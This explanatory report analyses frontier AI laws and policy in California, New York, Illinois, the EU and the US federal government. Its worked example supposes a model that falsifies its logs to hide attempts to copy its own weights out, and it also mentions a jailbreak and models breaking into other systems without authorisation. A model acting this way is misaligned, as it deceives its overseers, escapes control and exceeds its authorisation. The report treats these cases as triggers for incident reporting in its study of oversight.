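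The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must be competent for the work and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Illinois does not license or approve auditors, and its law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards" without naming any.

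The company must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published under the act. It may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make sense for material that a spy would want, but they could slow down a thorough auditor.

The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also describe the methods used and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get the redacted copy and can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact trade secrets and security details, so the auditor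 may know more than the regulator.

The Illinois law requires a third-party auditor to check whether a company has met its duties on frameworks and disclosure, but the auditor does not have to test a model. A company with a vague framework could therefore pass easily. The audit also doesn't cover the separate section on incident reports, so an auditor might never ask whether the company reported everything it should have. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes the law more broadly, as enabling "independent inspections of AI systems".

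The best feature of the Illinois audit is that it gives an outsider access to unredacted evidence every year. California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework but has no routine way to learn of a breach, apart from a whistleblower or the company's own publications.

### A worked example

A hypothetical San Francisco company has revenue of $600 million a year and staff in New York City and Chicago. In late 2026 it starts to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold. Its revenue qualifies it as a large frontier developer. Early in 2027, employees in all three cities start using the finished model to write code. The company doesn't sell it or give anyone else access.

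California requires the company to publish a framework that covers internal use, and to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from that use, by default every three months. New York requires the same summaries, a detailed framework, and a disclosure statement by 1 January 2027. Illinois also requires the statement and the summaries, but does not require a framework until 2028. None of the three states requires a public report on the model, because the company has not deployed it.

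At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers discover that the model has been falsifying its activity logs to hide attempts to copy its own weights to an outside server. Nobody had set up a test to provoke this. Deceiving the developer to get around monitoring is on all three states' lists if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and an attempt to escape makes a strong case that it does. The company then faces these deadlines:

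- **Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m.:** if the engineers have found an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. All three states set this 24-hour limit.
- **Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m.:** the company must report to DIGIT in New York, and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois.
- **Tuesday 16 March:** the company must report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

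The deadline is less clear if the engineers only suspect an incident on Monday and confirm it on Wednesday. Illinois counts from when the company learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. New York's law counts from that point "or" from when the company determines that there was an incident, without making clear which prevails. A cautious company would count from Monday. It would probably also send California its report on Thursday, since the basic contents are the same: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description.

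After reporting an incident, the company can keep using the model. None of the three laws lets an agency order it to stop or requires it to tell the public about the incident. The reports are exempt from public records requests. California's emergency office must compile anonymized figures every year from 1 January 2027, New York's office from 2028 and Illinois's agency from 2029. If there are few incidents, readers may learn little from the totals.

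If the company tells no one, the fines for a single first violation in each state would total at most $3 million, or 0.5% of its annual revenue. That is a small deterrent for a company with a valuable secret to protect. However, an employee could still report it, and from 2028 the Illinois auditor might find the evidence.

### The case for starting with disclosure

The American Enterprise Institute's October 2026 survey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. It also says transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. The point about changing technology is a good argument for the framework duty in particular, because a developer must review its framework every year. A detailed rule from 2023 on testing chatbots might have been useless against an agent that breaks into another company's network.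 The duty also adds little work for developers, because most of them had already promised to write frameworks.

The company in the example could satisfy most of its duties under the three laws with one detailed framework and one early incident report sent to several addresses, even though Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws. A developer could also meet California's or New York's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, once the state had designated one. Illinois would accept an equivalent federal rule for the rest of its act too, but only if the rule also required outside audits.

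The most sensitive reports are confidential, and each state receives its own. California and Illinois may pass incident reports to their own officials and to the federal government, while New York may share them with "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include other states. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing the reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

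California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", though only the legislature can change them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's implementation of SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. New York and Illinois have already copied California's definitions, so a threshold that is outdated in California's law would be outdated in theirs too.

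The governors of California and New York are considering requirements that go beyond disclosure. In September 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight". Hochul has said that New York could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler. She would probably need a new statute for that, because the RAISE Act's power to add duties covers only reporting and publication.

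## What does the European Union require of frontier developers?

Frontier developers that offer models in the European Union must assess and reduce the severe risks from those models, whereas the American state laws mostly require them to disclose how they handle such risks. The European Commission can also require a company to withdraw a model, which no agency in California, New York or Illinois can do. This power and the developers' duties come from a small part of the AI Act that covers general-purpose models. News reports often confuse that part with the Act's much longer rules for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, which the Act calls "high-risk".

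### The 2023 dispute over self-regulation

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament wanted one, and ChatGPT had made the subject urgent by the time Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have published a technical summary of each model, and there would have been no penalties at first for breaking a code. The three governments argued that the danger lies in how people use a model rather than in the technology, much as IBM's Montgomery had told the US Senate. They also wanted to protect their start-ups, especially Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

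Supporters of binding rules replied that a small company building on someone else's model can't inspect or repair it, so rules on uses alone would put the burden on the wrong firms. The Parliament and the member states reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online, and formally approved it the following spring. The deal made the duties binding but kept codes as a way for companies to show that they comply. Mistral and Aleph Alpha have since signed the code.

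### Which models the rules cover

*Article 53* in the European Commission's online text of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers that release their weights under an open licence are exempt from the first two requirements, unless the model is in the Act's top category, models "with systemic risk".

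Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, regardless of the developer's revenue. Under Article 52, a developer may argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence, and the Commission decides.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. According to European Commission guidance, a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive. A small laboratory that trained a very capable hacking agent at low cost could therefore fall under the EU's rules but not California's. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

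The threshold is easier to update than California's. The Commission can amend it by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months.

### The duties, and when they begin

*Article 55*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, gives the developers of systemic-risk models four further duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
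- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The Act is unclear about how far these duties apply during training. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On its own, that definition would exempt a model until its release. But the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can fall before training starts, because training takes "considerable planning", including allocating computing power in advance, according to a passage of the Act quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Article 55 also expressly covers risks from development.

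The EU rules are best read as requiring notification, risk assessment and security to start before release if the developer intends to sell the model. The duties to inform customers and publish a summary of the training data apply once the model is on the market.

The AI Act's duties may apply to a model that its developer uses only internally. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) denies systemic-risk models the exception for purely internal use, which suggests that the duties could cover a model that only helps to build its successor. The Commission acknowledges that its reading of the Act is not authoritative, so only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

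### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 is short and general, so a developer needs to know what counts as enough testing or mitigation. The Safety and Security chapter of the code answers this in ten commitments and several technical appendices. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describe a process that a signatory must complete before it places a model on the market:

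1. **Write a framework.** The developer sets out "risk tiers" for its models, the safeguards each tier would need, and who in the company is responsible. It must also estimate when it will have a model that reaches a higher tier than any of its existing ones, and describe whether governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to proceed.
2. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer must look for others too, and write scenarios showing how each could lead to harm.
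3. **Analyse each risk.** This combines tests of the model with outside information, such as incident databases and forecasts. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** If they are not, the developer adds safeguards or tighter security and returns to step 2.
5. **Report to the AI Office.** A "model report" describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead.

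The developer continues lighter tests throughout training, at trigger points it chooses in advance, such as a given amount of compute. After release, the developer must monitor the model and review its own framework at least once a year.

Suppose a company commits on Monday 4 January 2027 to a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, plans to release the model in Europe on 1 June, and has signed the code. Its deadlines are:

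- **18 January:** notify the Commission.
- **15 February:** confirm the framework, which is due within four weeks of notification.
- **22 February:** give the AI Office an unredacted copy, due within five business days.
- **1 June:** submit the model report, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and complete it within 15 business days.

Step 4 turns the promise companies made in Seoul, to stop when the risks are intolerable, into something a regulator can examine. The developer still chooses its own definition of "acceptable", which is a large gap because Stelling and colleagues found companies' frameworks weak on this point. But signatories must justify their criteria to the AI Office, and their frameworks must be "state of the art", a minimum that California does not set. Most frameworks fall well short of the best practice among their peers, which gives the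 Commission a strong argument against a signatory whose framework is vague.

The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test models, unless a model is about as safe as one that has already passed or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Even the Illinois audit doesn't require testing the model.

Incident reporting is also broader than in the American laws. The code's deadline for a first report is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Breaches include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights outside the developer's systems. A signatory would therefore have to report stolen weights within five days, even if nobody was hurt. The break-in by OpenAI's agent would probably count too, since the code includes cyberattacks in the same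 category.

The public learns less than the regulator because signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. California makes the framework itself public but gives officials no routine right to an unredacted copy.

### What signing changes

A signatory can cite the code as evidence that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses to sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Only a formal European standard creates a presumption of compliance, and the code says that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a wiki article, therefore overstates the code's effect when it says regulators will assume that a company following the code meets the law.

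Signing the code may also reduce a fine, because under Article 101 the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that, in practice, signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories. The Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 companies that signed in full, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI supported the safety chapter and signed only that, calling the copyright provisions an overreach. It must show compliance on copyright and transparency by other means.

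Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026 either.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the timetable for frontier developers.

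| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models, including Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Compliance for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
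| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 111*. This concession is bigger than it looks, because it covers OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the code's chairs named as examples of models subject to the safety chapter in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Few customers may still be using those models by the deadline.

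The Omnibus made some smaller changes that affect frontier developers. The Commission no longer needs a formal legal act to approve a code, but it must publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate. More importantly, the AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. For those systems, it can enter and seal business premises, question staff, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The Omnibus did not add equivalent inspection powers for the underlying model.

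### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

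Under Article 93, the Commission may also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a company that ignores the request. The article covers requests for measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and legal representatives, but it omits Article 55. To demand that a developer mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern". It could still fine the developer directly for breaching Article 55. Nothing in Article 93 expressly lets the Commission stop a training run, and withdrawing an open model would not delete copies already downloaded.

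The AI Office has so far relied on persuasion. From August 2025 it received information from developers and held technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice", keeping its formal powers in reserve in case talks fail. Its most forceful known step is the set of information requests that, by Mills's account, it sent to more than 30 companies on 1 September 2026. As of early December, no fine or withdrawal under these rules is publicly known. The Commission opened a formal investigation in January 2026 after xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images, but it acted against the platform X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

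Four months is too short to judge an enforcement agency, since complex EU investigations often take years. Staffing is a better reason for doubt. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus includes a promise of "adequate resources" for the office, but the normal EU budget process determines its funding.

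### Objections and replies

Industry mainly complains that the rules are burdensome and came before companies knew how to follow them. In July 2025 more than 40 European executives, including the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused, but later agreed to delay the high-risk rules because the technical standards were late. That reason applies less to frontier models, whose developers had a code to follow, although it came out only three weeks before their duties began. The AI Office also acknowledged that signatories might need time for some measures, such as cybersecurity, according to the Commission's answers to questions about the code.

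Meta is right that the code is more detailed than the Act. The code includes risk tiers and forecasts of future capabilities, which aren't in Article 55. But a company that finds these excessive can propose another method, and without a code it would have to guess what the Commission expects. Bertuzzi reported that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could decline, although the prospect of closer scrutiny puts pressure on the others.

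Civil society groups mostly think the code is too weak. The Future Society, a nonprofit that took part in the drafting, objected in 2025 that the AI Office could receive key information only after a model was on sale. The 15-day extension for model reports makes this criticism fair, because copies of an open model can spread worldwide in a day. Rights groups objected that the compulsory list of risks omits discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights. These rules also don't give victims a right to sue, and the Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability.

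The chairs reply that the chapter required "difficult trade-offs" under legal constraints and is still the best framework of its kind. As a text, it probably is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The objection about late information is the most serious. The AI Office could partly address it without new legislation by questioning developers about their frameworks in the months between notification and release, if it had enough staff to read them.

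## What has the US government imposed without a new statute?

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. Presidents have instead used statutes that Congress passed for other purposes, such as preparing industry for war and controlling exports. Two measures under these statutes bound frontier developers. The first required them to report large training runs and lasted less than 15 months, and the second was an order against Anthropic that lasted 18 days. Otherwise the government has mostly made requests, which companies have found hard to refuse.

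### Biden's reporting duty

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defense and demand information from it. The order required any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, its security measures, who held the weights, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. The order gave officials no power to stop a training run or a release.

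President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Epoch AI dated the first model above the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP to February 2025, so the order probably covered some plans and unfinished training runs but no publicly available general-purpose model. California, New York and Illinois later adopted the same threshold.

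### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

For the next year or so Trump mostly removed AI rules, and in December 2025 he issued an order targeting state AI laws too. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find hidden flaws in real software and exploit them without human help. In May, Trump nearly signed an order giving the government 90 days to review such models, according to Ferren and Nguyen in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. He pulled it over concerns that the delay would hurt American companies competing with China, and on 2 June he signed an order that allows 30 days instead.

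The order's text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with four steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides what score on the classified cyber tests makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts.
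3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days in step 3 run until the trusted partners get the model. Press reports often misdescribed them as a wait before public release, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves, so in principle the public might never get it.

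The order is meant to give hospitals, banks and utilities time to fix their software before attackers get a similar model. Ferren doubts that they will have long enough. Finding flaws is often easier than fixing them, and many school districts and water plants struggle to install the fixes they already have. The process also covers only cyberattacks, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

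The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing, in section 3(c), only prevents officials from treating section 3 as authority for a licensing system. It doesn't stop them from using other laws, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have. The administration gave up little by including the disclaimer, because a president can't create a licensing system without some basis in statute, as the Just Security essay argues.

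### The order against Anthropic

Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those other laws. It had often sent is-informed letters about chip exports to China, usually to stop sales to particular customers. The 12 June letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5 applied to every foreigner, including those on Anthropic's staff in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A second article in Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, calls the letter's breadth unprecedented.

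The government was reportedly worried about a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. An American company had told senior officials that researchers could use one to reach the models' full hacking abilities, such as writing working attack code. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), declined to confirm or deny this at a House hearing in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models shared them.

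Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. Three days later, Commerce sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable until Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

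### Was the letter lawful?

The letter cited two authorities, and neither fits well.

The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when an export could end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Such a service would want a model that writes attack code, so the worry was reasonable, but the letter restricted Canadians and Germans as much as Russians. Commerce could argue that only a worldwide rule would work, because a spy can easily pose as a customer in a friendly country. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using this regulation so broadly.

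The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It has no list of countries, so it suits a worldwide rule better. However, it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process set out in the same section.

This makes the lack of interagency review a legal issue. Kessler told the House that an is-informed letter, unlike a licence application, doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That is a good answer under the first authority. Under the second, Commerce would also have to show that the process had identified this kind of technology, and Kessler's reported testimony doesn't settle whether it had.

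Both authorities also depend on whether using a model counts as an export. Export rules cover sending technology abroad and "releasing" it to a foreigner inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. BIS said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and this suggests that BIS doesn't already have it.

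Commerce's best reply is distillation, in which a rival collects a huge number of a model's answers and trains its own model on them. If enough answers let someone copy a model's abilities, access could amount to a slow release. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software, where a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports cover only the source code. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein offers another theory, that some individual answers could themselves be controlled technology. This is more promising for attack code than for most answers, but the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular outputs.

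Export rules also exempt published software, which the Harvard essay considers a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the controls. The exemption seems a poor fit, because Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 and kept the weights secret. But it creates a problem for Commerce. If giving a customer access "releases" the model, then Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the general public, which resembles publishing it. A developer that posts its weights online would have a much stronger claim to the exemption. Export law may therefore be weakest against open models, which are also the hardest to withdraw.

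Commerce's case was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly and weakest for ordinary customers. Yet in its second letter, Commerce exempted those employees from the rule on Mythos 5, while the public still had to wait.

A court may never settle these questions, since Commerce lifted the restrictions a week after Legion LegalTech sued. Such lawsuits are also hard to win because the export-control statute exempts most of these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Challengers therefore have to show that Commerce exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution. Without a ruling, Commerce could send another company a similar letter without knowing whether the first was lawful.

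### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On 26 June, the day of Commerce's second letter, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 model. It had planned a general release, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. No public order required OpenAI to wait. Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to reach a general release as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

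*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that about 100 organisations were on the approved list that summer, but the government published no criteria for choosing them. A place on the list could be worth a lot of money, because a security company with early access can find and fix security flaws in its clients' systems while its competitors wait.

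In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that Order 14409 had called for, and declined to publish it. On 9 September a coalition of advocates asked for its release (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). The administration had also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian testing body, to stop publishing its model assessments.

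Some secrecy makes sense, because the details of a test could show an adversary which attacks worry the NSA most, but that doesn't justify hiding the whole framework. De Mooy, who accepts that governments should review dangerous models before release, notes that export rules on encryption have long combined public thresholds with classified methods. An exporter could look up the key length that triggered a review without learning how the government broke codes. An AI developer also needs to know which abilities will trigger a review, how long it can last, and where to appeal.

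### The September accord

AI models also broke into other organisations' systems in a series of incidents over the summer. Anthropic alone reported four cases of its models doing so without authorisation. Trump responded on 29 September by signing an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

The longest published extracts of the accord, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", are in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

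- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this.

The accord is more ambitious than the state laws in two ways. It covers training as well as deployment, and the outside auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls work, whereas an auditor in Illinois checks whether a company has complied with its own framework and the statute. But the published extracts don't define a frontier model, set an acceptable level of risk or require anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

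The accord also has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but disagreed about how soon more would be needed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the job as done. At the same event, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

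The original text had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the White House's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House's statement.

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
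| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for putting technical controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| "Aim to" have independent directors meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year, which is an improvement on the White House commitments of 2023. It is harder to know what the auditor will do. The companies don't need minimum standards until a month after they hire their auditors, so the auditors may at first have little to measure them against. The accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Still, it should bring in outside auditors a year before the Illinois law does.

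### Is this licensing in all but name?

The main critic is the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that opposes much of Trump's agenda. Its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together they do in practice. The Commerce Department forced one company's models off the market, and two weeks later a rival delayed its launch when the government asked. After that, the article argues, developers could hardly regard the secret framework as voluntary.

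The administration says that participation is optional and that Commerce acted against two specific models because of the risks they posed. Commerce was also able to act shortly after Anthropic released the models, whereas a new regulation could have taken months and a new statute much longer. Kessler told the House that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Kessler also gave the critics their best evidence when Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. His reply described a voluntary process backed by a threat. He said any company tempted to ignore the process in the June order now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models.

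The critics are right to call what happened in June licensing. Anthropic literally needed a licence before foreigners could use two of its models, and OpenAI waited for approval even though it was under no such order. But the term goes too far as a description of a permanent system, because no law requires a developer to submit a model, and the government's power to refuse approval rests on a legal theory that may not survive in court.

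The threat also has practical limits. The letter didn't prohibit American citizens from using the models. It shut the models down worldwide only because Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality in time. A developer that checked its customers' nationality in advance could keep serving Americans under the same letter, though it might still lose the foreign researchers on its staff. A company that trained a dangerous model using only American employees, and kept it on its premises, might not need an export licence.

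In some ways the arrangement is worse for developers than a licensing law, which would normally include published criteria, a deadline for decisions, written reasons and a right of appeal. Without these, officials can more easily favour friends or punish enemies. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, because in February the Pentagon had designated it a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to waive its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nothing public proves that this dispute influenced the June letter, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the process is secret. The Just Security essay on chokepoints adds that large companies may like the arrangement, since they have access to the White House that smaller rivals lack.

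The two sides disagree less on substance than the word "licensing" suggests. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" under a transparent statutory process. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. They mainly object to a president holding that power without rules. Congress may soon scrutinize how the administration has used it. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will use hearings and subpoenas to examine the administration's AI policy, including export controls.

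### How a voluntary promise can become enforceable

Breaking the accord carries no penalty in itself, but a company that misleads people about a public promise it made can break other laws.

The broadest of these is consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general have similar powers. Suppose a signatory advertises that independent auditors test the safeguards on all its models, when the auditors have only read its policies. The FTC or a state could act if customers would reasonably rely on the claim. Failing to keep a promise is harder to punish, unless the company never meant to keep it or continued to advertise it afterwards. Vague wording also helps the company, since a court would struggle to decide whether its controls were "robust".

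Federal enforcement of this kind seems unlikely for now. Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. State enforcement is a more serious threat, because a large developer that writes the accord's controls into the safety framework California requires must follow them or risk a fine.

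Contracts are another route. A bank that buys access to a model could require the developer to keep an outside auditor, and cancel the contract or sue if the developer doesn't. A federal agency could include the same term, and a contractor that knowingly lied about meeting it to get paid could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. The accord itself probably isn't a contract, because the companies get nothing definite in return for their promises.

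Investors can also sue over false statements that matter to a company's value. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company all have public shareholders, and Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such warnings partly protect a company, since investors can't easily sue over a danger they knew of. They offer less protection if the company describes something that has already happened as a future possibility.

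WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. That advice could make companies more honest, or just more reluctant to promise anything specific. None of these laws requires a company to keep a voluntary promise forever, so a company can usually avoid liability by openly withdrawing the promise before breaking it.

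## What have other governments promised, and what have they passed?

South Korea, Japan and China have passed laws that apply to AI developers, though only South Korea's sets a compute threshold. The UK government promised binding rules for frontier developers in 2024 but still has not introduced a bill.

### The United Kingdom: a promise without a bill

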